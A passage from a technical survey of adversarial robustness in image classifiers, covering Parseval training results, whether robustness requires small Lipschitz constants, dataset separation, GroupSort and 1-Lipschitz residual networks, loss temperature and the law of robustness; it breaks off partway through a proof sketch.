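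| MNIST, small convolutional | PGD, ε = 0.1 | 26.17 | 23.06 | Yan and colleagues |
| MNIST, fully connected | PGD, ε = 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.18 | Yan and colleagues |

Only one row, for the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, shows a gain of more than about two points. Parseval training also raised the average ℓ2 distance that the C&W attack needed on that network, from 0.29 to 0.33.

Yan and colleagues also ran FGSM at three strengths, and their results follow the pattern of the 2017 table. On the same small network, Parseval training raised accuracy from 61.62% to 69.19% under the weakest attack and from 37.84% to 50.43% under the middle one. Under the strongest attack, it lowered accuracy from 23.85% to 22.13% on that network and from 33.56% to 17.74% on the network-in-network model.

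Fine-tuning may be an unfair test of a method that changes the weights slowly. On MNIST, fine-tuning lasted about five epochs with β = 0.0001. With batches of 100, that would be 3,000 updates, too few to halve a singular value's deviation from 1. All of these groups were also promoting rival methods, so they had less reason to tune Parseval training than their own methods.

*Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (2020) describes a test with a much stricter constraint. The test used fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units and β = 0.5, which makes the update a step of the Björck–Bowie iteration. Under a 100-step PGD attack, these networks were less robust than a Lipschitz-regularised kernel method, which classifies each input by comparing it with stored examples. The comparison included no ordinary network, so it does not show how much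 the strict constraint helped. For CIFAR-10, the attack did not alter the images themselves but 512 features that a separate residual network had extracted.

None of these tests used AutoAttack or the 8/255 budget on CIFAR-10 images, so Parseval networks have no figure comparable with the entries on RobustBench. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, still list Parseval networks among the defences that modify the model, and cite the better results of *Deep Defense*.

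## Is smoothness necessary?

The later tests of Parseval training leave two explanations open. Either the method failed to make the networks smooth enough, or a robust network doesn't have to be smooth. Someone who says that robustness requires smoothness could be making any of four claims:

- Every layer of a robust network has a small norm.
- A robust network has a small global Lipschitz constant.
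- A robust network has a small local Lipschitz constant around real images.
- Some smooth score function gives the same labels as the robust network, whether or not the network computes it.

Only the last claim is true in general, although robust networks do tend to have gentler slopes around real images.

### The scale of the scores

Any network with a finite Lipschitz constant L becomes 1-Lipschitz if we divide all its scores by L. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) points out that this changes neither the accuracy nor the robustness. Every predicted label stays the same, so the network has the same adversarial examples as before. The size of the constant therefore doesn't determine robustness by itself, and only the margin relative to the slope can matter.

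Ordinary training also inflates the scale. Béthune and colleagues prove that if the log-loss on a training set with at least two classes approaches zero, the network's Lipschitz constant must approach infinity. Suppose the sign of a single score s gives the label, so a correctly classified image has a loss of ln(1 + e^(−|s|)). A loss of 0.01 requires |s| = 4.6, so the scores of two images with different labels are 9.2 apart. Reducing the loss to 0.0001 requires |s| = 9.2, which widens the gap to 18.4. The distance between the images is the same, so the lower limit on the slope doubles, even if every input keeps its label.

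Scale also explains a disagreement about whether a small Lipschitz constant hurts accuracy. Liang and Huang argue that it can, because no 1-Lipschitz function fits 1/x well between 0.5 and 1, where the slope is as large as 4. This limits a network that has to output the value of 1/x. But a classifier that only has to decide whether 1/x is above or below 1.5 can use the score (1/x − 1.5)/4, which is 1-Lipschitz on that interval and always has the right sign.

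### Small layer norms

Liang and Huang break the argument against large layer norms into three steps. The argument is that large norms give the network a large global Lipschitz constant, that this makes its local constant around the images large, and that a large local constant lets a small perturbation change the label.

Large layer norms don't imply a large global Lipschitz constant, because layers can cancel. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 1,000 and the second by 0, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0 and the second by 1,000. Both layers have a norm of 1,000, but together they output zero for every input, so the network's Lipschitz constant is 0. Liang and Huang use this construction to prove that a network with a Lipschitz constant of 0 can have arbitrarily large layer norms. This is an extreme case, but the product of the layer norms is also a very loose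 bound for trained networks.

They also trained four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10, each with ordinary training and with three forms of adversarial training, and computed the ℓ∞ norms of the layers. The adversarially trained networks were far more robust, yet their layer norms were similar to those of the ordinary networks or larger. Small layer norms are therefore not necessary for robustness, at least at the level adversarial training reaches.

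In a second experiment, Liang and Huang tested whether reducing the norms improves robustness. They trained the same architectures with weight decay, with penalties on the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm of each layer, or with singular values clipped at a maximum. All these networks had almost no accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255 or 8/255 in ℓ∞, so the comparison uses 1/255, a single brightness step. The table gives the percent accuracy under that attack for the strongest setting of each method in the main experiment.

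| Network | No penalty | Weight decay | Clipping at 0.5 | ℓ1 penalty | ℓ∞ penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 48.8 | 56.5 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 28.2 | 35.2 | 24.5 | 20.0 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 23.5 | 30.5 | 33.6 | 28.6 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8 | 23.7 | 27.7 | 29.2 | 23.2 |

Accuracy under attack fell in all 16 cases, by 2 to 17 percentage points. The researchers describe the harm as slight, which fits the milder settings better than these. Some milder settings improved accuracy under attack, such as clipping at 1.5, which raised ResNet-18 from 37.0% to 43.2%. Robustness did not fall steadily as the constraint tightened, since the same network reached 44.1% with clipping at 0.1.

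This is good evidence against penalising layer norms as a defence, but weak evidence about networks with a small global constant, because the penalties probably didn't produce any. Liang and Huang noticed that the norms of the batch normalisation layers sometimes grew very large, apparently compensating for the smaller norms elsewhere. They repeated the norm-penalty runs with those norms capped at 5 and found much the same robustness, but ten layers with a norm of 5 can still multiply the bound on the global constant by nearly ten million.

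### A small global constant

Suppose two data points, −1 and +1, have different labels, and a classifier predicts the label from the sign of tanh(1000x). The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shape, and the factor of 1,000 squeezes almost all of the rise into a narrow strip around zero. The slope is steepest at zero, where it is 1,000, so the global Lipschitz constant is 1,000. The scores at the data points are almost exactly −1 and 1, so this constant guarantees their labels only within a distance of about 0.001.

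No perturbation smaller than 1 changes either label, because the sign changes only at zero, so the guarantee understates the robustness a thousandfold. A local Lipschitz constant gives a much better guarantee here, because the slope within 0.9 of either point is below 10⁻⁸⁰, which is small enough to guarantee the label throughout that neighbourhood.

Liang and Huang prove a general version for neural networks. If inputs of different classes are more than 2ε apart, a network can label every input correctly under every perturbation up to ε and still have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant. In their proof, the data lies in a cube with coordinates between 0 and 1. To make the Lipschitz constant large, they require clearly different outputs on two regions outside the cube and move these regions closer together.

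This proof is incomplete for images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the steep part lies outside the range of valid images, so the network could still have a small Lipschitz constant over all valid images. The tanh example avoids this problem because its steep part lies between the data points. That steep part is harmless only because its distance from both points is greater than the perturbation budget.

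Liang and Huang also tested the best CIFAR-10 model that Li and colleagues had released, which was built with exactly orthogonal convolutions to have a small global Lipschitz constant. Under AutoAttack at 8/255 in ℓ∞, it kept 8.4% accuracy, while the best published defences at the time reached 59.5%. Its accuracy on unaltered images was also low, at 72.2%. They saw this as a reason to doubt that controlling norms is effective.

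However, this attack is far outside the range for which such networks are built. The usual ℓ2 radius for certifying CIFAR-10 networks was then 36/255, or about 0.14, and *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) uses it too. The ℓ∞ attack allows perturbations with ℓ2 lengths of up to 1.74, about twelve times as large. The orthogonal network's 8.4% accuracy is still higher than that of the networks with norm penalties, which was practically zero at 8/255. But the orthogonal network also has a different activation function and architecture, so its higher accuracy isn't clean evidence for smoothness either.

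The results differ at the smaller radius, an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. Leino and colleagues trained networks with a loss that favours a large margin relative to an upper bound on the global constant. Under a PGD attack with that budget, their CIFAR-10 network classified 69.2% of test images correctly, compared with 31.9% for an ordinary network. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 77.0%, against 85.7% for the ordinary network. A small global constant isn't necessary for robustness, but training for a large margin relative to the constant can help considerably.

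### A small local constant

A nearby adversarial example implies a steep local slope. If the margin at x is m and the label changes at distance d, the formula for the certified radius implies a local Lipschitz constant of at least m/(√2 d). The reverse doesn't hold, because a score can rise and fall steeply without the label changing.

For the data points −1 and +1, the score x(2 + sin(1000x)) has the same sign as x, because the second factor always lies between 1 and 3. Both labels are therefore again stable under every perturbation smaller than 1. But the slope reaches about 1,000 within 0.01 of each data point. At x = 1 the score is 2.83, so even the local Lipschitz constant guarantees the label only for perturbations up to about 0.003.

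A practical defence uses the same loophole. In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) average the class probabilities of an ordinary network with high accuracy and a robust one. If the robust network has a certified Lipschitz constant, the average can have a certified radius even if the ordinary network is arbitrarily steep around every image.

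Suppose the robust network has a weight of 0.8 and the ordinary one 0.2. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the ordinary network can reduce the correct class's lead by at most 0.2. If the robust network's lead stays above 0.25 throughout the neighbourhood, it contributes more than 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so the label can't change. With a version that adjusts the weights for each image, Bai and colleagues reached 85.21% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 images and 38.72% under AutoAttack at 8/255 in ℓ∞.

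Most robust networks are nonetheless much less steep around real images than ordinary ones. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this for several training methods. For each test image x, they searched within the ℓ∞ budget for the point x′ with the largest ratio

(|F₁(x) − F₁(x′)| + … + |F_K(x) − F_K(x′)|) / ‖x − x′‖∞,

using ten gradient steps, and then averaged the ratios over the test images.

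The table gives this average slope and the accuracy, in percent, on unaltered images and on images attacked with ten steps of PGD. The budget is 0.031, or about 8/255, for CIFAR-10 and 0.005 for Restricted ImageNet, which contains some of ImageNet's classes. Gradient regularisation penalises steep gradients at the training images, and local linearity regularisation penalises curvature around them. TRADES adds a penalty, weighted by β, on the difference between the outputs for an image and its attacked version.

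| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-10 slope | ImageNet clean | ImageNet PGD | ImageNet slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81 | 0.00 | 425.71 | 93.47 | 7.89 | 32,228.51 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.74 | 21.32 | 28.53 | 88.51 | 62.14 | 886.75 |
| Local linearity | 91.44 | 22.05 | 94.68 | 93.44 | 52.62 | 4,795.66 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51 | 43.51 | 26.23 | 90.33 | 82.25 | 287.97 |
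| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96 | 43.66 | 28.01 | 92.27 | 79.90 | 2,144.66 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 13.05 | 88.92 | 82.13 | 200.90 |

Adversarial training doesn't penalise the slope, yet it reduced the slope on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 16, from 425.71 to 26.23. At the full budget of 0.031, this lowers the total amount the scores can move from 13.2 to 0.81. In these experiments, at least, training for robustness made the scores smoother around the images.

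However, smoothness and robustness are only loosely related. On CIFAR-10, gradient regularisation and TRADES with β = 1 gave almost the same slope, but the TRADES network was twice as accurate under attack. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 gave more than twice the slope of gradient regularisation, but its accuracy under attack was 79.90%, compared with 62.14%. A smoother network can also be less robust. On MNIST, with the smaller of two architectures, TRADES with β = 6 had a slope of 2.87 and 93.68% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training had a slope of 8.84 and 97.21% accuracy.

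The scale of the scores may explain some of these exceptions. Yang and colleagues didn't divide the slopes by the margins, so a network with small scores looks smooth even if its margins are just as small. The average slope can also be low while many images lie close to a steep region.

When Yang and colleagues added dropout to TRADES with β = 6 on CIFAR-10, the slope fell from 13.05 to 8.13 and accuracy under attack rose from 48.58% to 52.32%. When they added it to adversarial training, the slope rose from 26.23 to 31.59, but accuracy under attack barely changed, going from 43.51% to 43.07%.

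### A smooth score for every robust classifier

The two steep scores for the data points −1 and +1 give the same labels as the score x, which is 1-Lipschitz and has absolute value 1 at both points. This smooth score guarantees that neither point's label changes under a shift smaller than 1, which is the full distance to the boundary at 0. Every classifier has a similar smooth score that gives the same labels.

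Suppose a classifier assigns the label + or − to every input. Its boundary consists of the points that have inputs of both labels arbitrarily close by. Let d(x) be the distance from x to the boundary, and define the signed distance s(x) as d(x) where the label is + and −d(x) where it is −. If the classifier is robust to radius r at every data point, s has three properties:

1. **It gives the same labels.** By definition, s(x) is positive where the label is + and negative where it is −, except on the boundary itself, where it is zero.
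2. **It is 1-Lipschitz.** Take any two inputs x and x′. If they have the same label, let b be the boundary point nearest to x′. Then d(x) ≤ ‖x − b‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + d(x′), so d(x) exceeds d(x′) by at most ‖x − x′‖, and the same holds with x and x′ exchanged. If they have different labels, the straight line between them crosses the boundary at some point c. Then d(x) + d(x′) ≤ ‖x − c‖ + ‖c − x′‖ = ‖x − x′‖, and the left-hand side is exactly the difference between s(x) and s(x′).
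3. **Its size is at least r at every data point.** All inputs within r of a data point have the same label, so no boundary point can be closer than r.

The converse also holds. If a 1-Lipschitz score has absolute value r at some input, it can't reach zero at any distance less than r, so the label can't change within that distance. Apart from perturbations of exactly r, a classifier is therefore robust to radius r at an input if and only if some 1-Lipschitz score gives the same labels and has absolute value at least r at that input. Smoothness is necessary in the sense that such a score must exist whenever the classifier is robust.

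The condition on size is essential because a smooth score with the right labels exists for fragile classifiers as well as robust ones. A fragile classifier's signed distance is just as smooth, but its value is tiny at images close to the boundary.

Béthune and colleagues state a closely related result as their Proposition 1. It covers any two-class classifier on a set of inputs X, provided the inputs with each label form a closed set, one that contains all its limit points. For any such classifier, there is a 1-Lipschitz function whose sign gives the same labels on X and whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. On the space of all possible images, only a classifier that gives every image the same label meets the condition, because two non-empty, disjoint closed sets can't fill a connected space. The result is useful when X consists of separate regions, one for each class, with a gap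 between them. Their function's zero set then runs midway through the gap.

They also show that certificates from the signed distance are exact, so |s(x)| is the true distance at which the label changes, not just a lower bound. An attacker can reach the boundary in one step by moving |s(x)| along the gradient, in the direction that brings s to zero. A single ℓ2 gradient step would therefore be as good as any other attack on a network that computed the signed distance exactly.

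The signed distance is much easier to define than to compute. Computing s(x) from the definition requires finding the shortest perturbation that changes the label, which a Lipschitz certificate was meant to avoid. The proof also doesn't show whether training would find a network that computes s.

### From local to global certificates

Hein and Andriushchenko preferred local constants because the global constant may reflect steep regions far from any image. Leino and colleagues proved a theorem showing that this advantage depends on the network and isn't inherent in the data. Suppose a two-class score f can certify every point in a finite set S to radius ε using local constants, meaning that |f(x)| > ε K(x) for each x in S, where K(x) is the local constant within ε of x. Then there is another score g that gives the same labels on S and certifies the same points to the same radius using its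 global constant K_g, meaning that |g(x)| > ε K_g for each x in S.

The proof assigns each input to the nearest point in S, which divides the space into cells. It then defines g(x) as the distance from x to the nearest boundary between cells with different labels, divided by ε and given the appropriate sign. The theorem guarantees that g and f agree on S, but not that they agree elsewhere. If S is the training set, g is the scaled signed distance to the decision boundary of a nearest-neighbour classifier, and it may label new images quite differently from f.

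The signed distance to f's own boundary gives a stronger result, because it agrees with f on every input off the boundary, even when S is infinite. Either way, the highest certified accuracy achievable on a given dataset is the same for global Lipschitz constants as for local ones.

Leino and colleagues caution that training may not find such functions and that the available upper bounds on the global constant may be too loose. On CIFAR-10, the upper bound on their own network's global constant was 15.8. The steepest slope they found anywhere was 11.0, and the steepest slope around a test image averaged 3.7. For the function g in the theorem, all three numbers would be equal. In the ordinary networks they measured, the slopes around the images were a negligible fraction of the global bound.

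### Are real classes far enough apart?

A smooth and robust classifier can be accurate only if images of different classes are far enough apart. Leino and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose a classifier gives two images different labels and is robust to radius ε at both. If the images were at most 2ε apart, their midpoint would lie within ε of each and would need both labels. The images must therefore be more than 2ε apart.

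Yang and colleagues call a dataset r-separated if inputs of different classes are always at least 2r apart. They checked whether real datasets meet this condition by searching for the closest pairs of images with different labels. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distances within the training set and between the test and training sets. The last column gives half the smaller of the two distances, which is the largest r consistent with these measurements.

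| Dataset | Usual ε | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair | Largest r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

In every dataset r exceeds the usual ε, by a factor of 1.5 for SVHN and more than 3 for the others. The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 training images. Two of these are copies of one picture with different labels, and the third is very noisy. Restricted ImageNet also contained a few duplicates and noisy images.

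An ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 means only that at least one of the 3,072 numbers differs by 54 brightness steps. Two different photographs rarely match more closely than that in every number. The ℓ2 distances are also large compared with the usual budget of 0.5. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. Half of that distance is 2.29, more than four times the budget.

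If the classes are r-separated, one can write down a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Let Xᵢ be the set of all inputs of class i. Yang and colleagues use the distance from x to this set, divided by r, as the score of class i, and choose the class with the lowest score. With the sign reversed, so that the highest score wins as usual, the scores are

Fᵢ(x) = −(distance from x to Xᵢ) / r.

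Moving x by some distance changes its distance to any set by no more than that, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. An input of class y is at distance 0 from its own class, so its score for y is 0. It is at least 2r from every other class, so its other scores are at most −2. A perturbation shorter than r changes each score by less than 1. The score for y therefore stays above −1 and the others stay below −1, so the predicted label remains correct.

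Yang and colleagues describe these scores as locally Lipschitz, but the same argument works for any two inputs, so 1/r is also a global bound. For CIFAR-10, with r = 0.106, each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 9.4 in ℓ∞. They conclude that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict on r-separated datasets. Earlier researchers had used a theoretical example to argue that the conflict is unavoidable. The two results are compatible because the features of both classes in that example follow overlapping bell curves, so the classes aren't r-separated for any r above zero.

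Huster and colleagues had proved a similar result two years earlier. They assume that training images with different labels are always more than c apart, and define a score that is 1 at each image of one class and −1 at each image of the other. The score changes linearly to 0 over a distance of c/2 from each image and is 0 everywhere else. It has a Lipschitz constant of 2/c and keeps the label of every training image correct under any perturbation shorter than c/2.

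Both constructions have a weakness in handling new images. The function of Huster and colleagues gives a score of 0, and hence no label, to any new image more than c/2 from every training image, and they expected it to generalise poorly. The sets Xᵢ in the other construction contain every possible input of each class, including images nobody has taken yet, so anyone who could compute the distances to them would already have solved the classification problem. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover only existing images and don't prove that the underlying classes are separated.

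If the construction can measure distances only from the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier. According to Bai and colleagues, classifiers that label an image by its nearest training images reach only about 35% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, whereas an adversarially trained ResNet can reach 50% even under attack.

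## What smooth networks can represent and what they cost to train

Every robust classifier has a smooth score that gives the same labels, but this helps only if a network can compute such a score and training can find it. Parseval regularisation and similar methods limit each layer's slope separately, which rules out some smooth functions along with the steep ones.

### The absolute value problem

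The simplest example is |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

To compute |x|, the first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), and the last layer adds the two numbers that ReLU returns. Both weight matrices have norm √2 in ℓ2, and their norms in ℓ∞ are 1 and 2. The product is 2 either way, because the norms account for both terms growing at once, although one of the terms is always zero. If we shrink the weights until the product is 1, the network computes |x|/2 instead.

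Huster and colleagues proved that, in ℓ∞, neither other weights nor extra layers can solve this problem. Their proof uses what they call intrinsic variability, which measures how much a function bends along a straight line. It is the sum of the sizes of all the changes in the function's slope along the line, plus the absolute slopes at the two ends. The slope of |x| changes once, from −1 to 1, so its intrinsic variability is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. A ReLU network whose layer norms multiply to k has an intrinsic variability of at most 2k along any line on which no input coordinate changes faster than the position on the line. A network that computes |x| therefore needs k ≥ 2.

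The proof bounds the variability layer by layer. A linear function with slope s has a variability of 2|s|, because its slope is s at both ends and never changes. Applying ReLU can't increase the variability. The variability of a weighted sum is at most the sum of the terms' variabilities, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Each layer can therefore multiply the variability by at most the layer's ℓ∞ norm.

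The mismatch grows with the number of bends. A zigzag whose slope alternates between 1 and −1 has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but with nine corners its variability is 9 × 2 + 2 = 20, so k must be at least 10. A sine wave that continues forever has infinite variability, so no finite k is enough.

This limit also affects classification. Suppose three data points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, have the labels +, − and +, and the sign of a single score gives the label. The score |x| − 1 keeps every label stable up to a distance of 1. Any score that is at least m at the outer points and at most −m in the middle has to fall and then rise, each time with a slope of at least m, so its variability is at least 4m. The theorem then gives k ≥ 2m. If the product of the layer norms is the only known bound on the slope, the certified radius m/k can't exceed 1/2 at all three points at once, whatever the weights.

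Huster and colleagues saw signs of such a limit on MNIST. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units and penalised the product of its two layer norms. The penalty increased the distance over which they could certify labels, but strengthening it lowered accuracy on unaltered images and eventually stopped improving the certificates. The certificates were about as weak on the training images as on new ones, which suggests that the networks were underfitting. Adding layers helped only slightly in ℓ2, and the deeper networks were hard to train in ℓ∞.

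Bounding the two layers together gave better certificates. The joint bound is the steepest slope over every combination of hidden units that are on or off, which is exactly 1 for |x|. Along one line through the input space, the trained network's variability was more than twice its joint bound, so no network whose product of layer norms equaled that bound could have computed the same function. The joint bound is still loose when it includes combinations of units that can never be on together.

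### Keeping the gradient's length

Anil and colleagues found the corresponding obstacle in ℓ2. They considered networks whose weight matrices have a spectral norm of at most 1 and whose activation function acts on each number separately, never decreases and is 1-Lipschitz, as ReLU is. If such a network has a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear, so these networks can't compute |x| or the signed distance to any curved boundary.

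Backpropagation computes the gradient with respect to the input by starting at the output and multiplying by the transpose of each weight matrix and the slopes of each activation layer. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, none of these steps can lengthen the gradient, so a gradient that starts with length 1 still has length 1 at the input only if every step preserves its length. A layer that always preserves the gradient's length is called gradient-norm preserving.

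ReLU shortens the gradient by setting the entries of inactive units to zero. Suppose we divide both matrices in the network for |x| by √2 so that their spectral norms are 1. In the backward pass, the last matrix turns the number 1 into (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. ReLU sets one entry to zero, leaving a length of 0.71, and the first matrix reduces this to 0.5. In a deep network, if half of the units are off in each layer and the gradient is spread evenly over them, each activation layer shortens the gradient by a factor of √2, so ten layers reduce it to 1/32 of its original length.

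A ReLU network can avoid this loss by keeping its units active, but this makes it more nearly linear. Anil and colleagues observed this on MNIST. In ordinary networks, almost no unit was active on more than 40% of the training images, whereas in the most tightly constrained networks, about 10% of the units were active on all of them and so added no nonlinearity. Even so, a ReLU network allowed a Lipschitz constant of 10 reached a maximum slope of only about 8 at the training images.

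They propose an activation function called GroupSort, which divides a layer's numbers into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is also called MaxMin and puts the larger number in each pair first. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so the gradient keeps its length. A network with MaxMin can also represent the absolute value function using weight matrices with a spectral norm of 1. The first layer produces (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and a last layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 returns |x|.

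The weight matrices must also preserve the gradient's length. Anil and colleagues proved that if a network with spectral norms of at most 1 has a slope of 1 almost everywhere, each matrix can be replaced by one whose singular values are all 1 without changing the function. This is a second reason to use orthonormal rows, as Parseval networks do, because backpropagation multiplies the gradient by Wᵀ, which preserves its length when the rows of W are orthonormal. However, ReLU activations between these matrices still shorten the gradient.

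To measure the effect of this, Anil and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks to maximize the difference between their average scores on two sets of points. They chose the sets so that the best possible function was a cone with slope 1, which gives a difference of exactly 1. The table shows the differences the networks reached.

| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
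|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ReLU networks achieved only about half of the possible difference, and adding depth helped little. A cone is a hard test because its slope is 1 everywhere. A classifier doesn't need a slope of 1 everywhere, but if its score rises more slowly than the distance to the boundary, the certified radius will be smaller than that distance.

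### What the approximation theorems cover

With sorting, constraints on each layer no longer exclude any smooth score. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with groups of two can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily well on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The theorem assumes that every weight matrix after the first has an ℓ∞ norm of at most 1, and that the first matrix is constrained so that each of its outputs is 1-Lipschitz in the chosen input norm.

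The proof approximates the target function f by combining linear functions. For any two inputs x and y, a single linear layer can match f at both, because f changes between them by no more than their distance. For a fixed x, each of these linear functions is nearly as large as f around its own y, so the maximum of finitely many of them is nowhere much below f and still equals f at x. The minimum of such maxima over finitely many points x is close to f everywhere. Networks can compute these maxima and minima because two networks can run side by side, and a final sorting layer returns the larger and the smaller of their outputs.

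Anil and colleagues left open whether the theorem also holds if every matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1. Their construction fails in that case because stacking two such matrices can produce one with a norm of √2. In practice, they found no function that these networks couldn't approximate.

ReLU can also work if the constraint applies to a suitable combination of operations instead of each one separately. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, studied residual blocks of the form

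x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖₂².

The block is 1-Lipschitz, although adding the constants of its two branches would give a bound of up to 3. Wherever the block is differentiable, its derivative is I − τWᵀDW, where D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the units that are on and zeros for the rest. This symmetric matrix has eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so multiplying by it can't lengthen any vector. With W = −1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the block computes x + 2 ReLU(−x), which is |x|. With W = (−1, 1)/√2 instead, it turns a pair of numbers into their maximum and minimum, as MaxMin does.

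Murari and colleagues proved that networks of these blocks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed and bounded set. The first version of their result needs unlimited width and does not constrain the norm of the first layer, so training has to control the slope of the whole network in some other way. The second version adds constrained linear layers between the blocks, which allows a fixed width of d + 3 for d inputs (3,075 for a CIFAR-10 image), but the depth is still unlimited. For functions with several outputs, such as the scores of a ten-class classifier, they proved only that a larger family, which includes networks that are not 1-Lipschitz, can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

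The two groups' theorems rule out one explanation for the low accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks, that controlling the slope layer by layer always excludes the functions a good classifier needs. But neither theorem limits the size of the network or shows that training will find the right weights.

### The loss function

Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the low accuracy to the loss. A 1-Lipschitz network can't raise its scores without limit, so the usual log-loss stays well above zero even on images it classifies correctly. In the two-class case the loss is

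ln(1 + e^(−τm)),

where m is the size of the score, counted as negative if the label is wrong. The temperature τ is a fixed number that multiplies the scores and is 1 by default. (It has nothing to do with the step size τ in the residual blocks.) For example, m = 0.34, the margin of the 1-Lipschitz network that Brau and colleagues examined, gives a loss of 0.54 at the default temperature, not far below the 0.69 of a score exactly on the boundary.

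At such small scores, the default loss can favour wide margins over correct labels. Suppose one network classifies ten images correctly with m = 0.1 each, while another gets nine right with m = 0.5 and one wrong with m = −0.5. At τ = 1, the average loss is 0.64 for the first network and 0.52 for the second, so minimising the loss favours the second, despite its error. At τ = 20, the losses are 0.13 and 1.00, which favours the first.

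When τm is small, the loss is approximately 0.69 − τm/2, so minimising it maximises the average of m and gives no separate reward for a correct label. Béthune and colleagues proved that the classifier with the highest average m can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 50%, even if the two classes don't overlap. As τ grows, the loss increasingly penalises wrong labels, and the best 1-Lipschitz function approaches the highest possible accuracy on the training images. Multiplying τ by 100 has the same effect on training as allowing a Lipschitz constant of 100. Training can make the same adjustment in an ordinary network by increasing its weights, so the default temperature does little harm there.

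Two experiments support this explanation. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 with random labels until it matched 99.96% of them. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the network's decision boundary must have been complicated enough to memorise nearly every image. On CIFAR-10 with its real labels, a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network reached 88.2% validation accuracy after they tuned the temperature, or the margin in a loss that stops decreasing once scores pass a set size. The network had no residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout.

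These figures measure accuracy on unaltered images, and the settings that raise it reduce the certified radii. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) measured both accuracy and certified robustness with a single 1-Lipschitz architecture. Their loss divides the scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t. With t = 0, the network reached 93.2% accuracy but 0.0% certified robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. With t = 0.1, accuracy fell to 76.8% and certified robust accuracy rose to 61.7%. The architecture can therefore be accurate or certifiably robust, but no value of t gave good results on both measures for new images.

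### The law of robustness

Fitting the training data smoothly may take far more parameters than fitting it at all. Bubeck and Sellke proved a result of this kind in 2021, which they called a universal law of robustness. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, restate its assumptions. There are n independent training examples with d numbers each, and the function comes from a family with p adjustable parameters. In addition:

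- The labels are numbers between −1 and 1 that contain noise. Their average variance at a given input, σ², is greater than zero.
- The parameters are not extremely large, and a small change to them changes the function only slightly.
- The inputs come from an isoperimetric distribution or a mixture of such distributions.

Suppose a function's mean squared error on the training data is at most σ² − η, with η > 0. It then fits the labels more closely than the true average label at each input would, so it has fitted some of the noise. With high probability, every such function in the family has a Lipschitz constant of at least

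L ≥ constant × η √(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors. The size of L is meaningful here because the function has to match labels between −1 and 1, which fixes its scale.

A distribution satisfies isoperimetry if every smooth function is nearly constant over almost all inputs drawn from it. Precisely, in d dimensions, the probability that a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant of the distribution. With d = 3,072, L = 1 and c = 1, the function differs from its mean by more than 0.1 on fewer than one input in two million. Isoperimetric distributions include the uniform distribution on a sphere of radius 1 and a normal distribution with variance 1/d in each coordinate.

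The proof has three steps:

1. **Fitting noise requires correlation with it.** If the error is below σ² by η, expanding the square shows that the average product of the noise and the function's output must be about η/2 or more.
2. **One fixed smooth function is unlikely to have this correlation.** Isoperimetry keeps its output within about L/√d of its mean at most inputs, and the noise multiplied by the mean averages out. The remaining correlation is typically of order L/√(nd), and the probability that it reaches η/2 is about exp(−constant × ndη²/L²).
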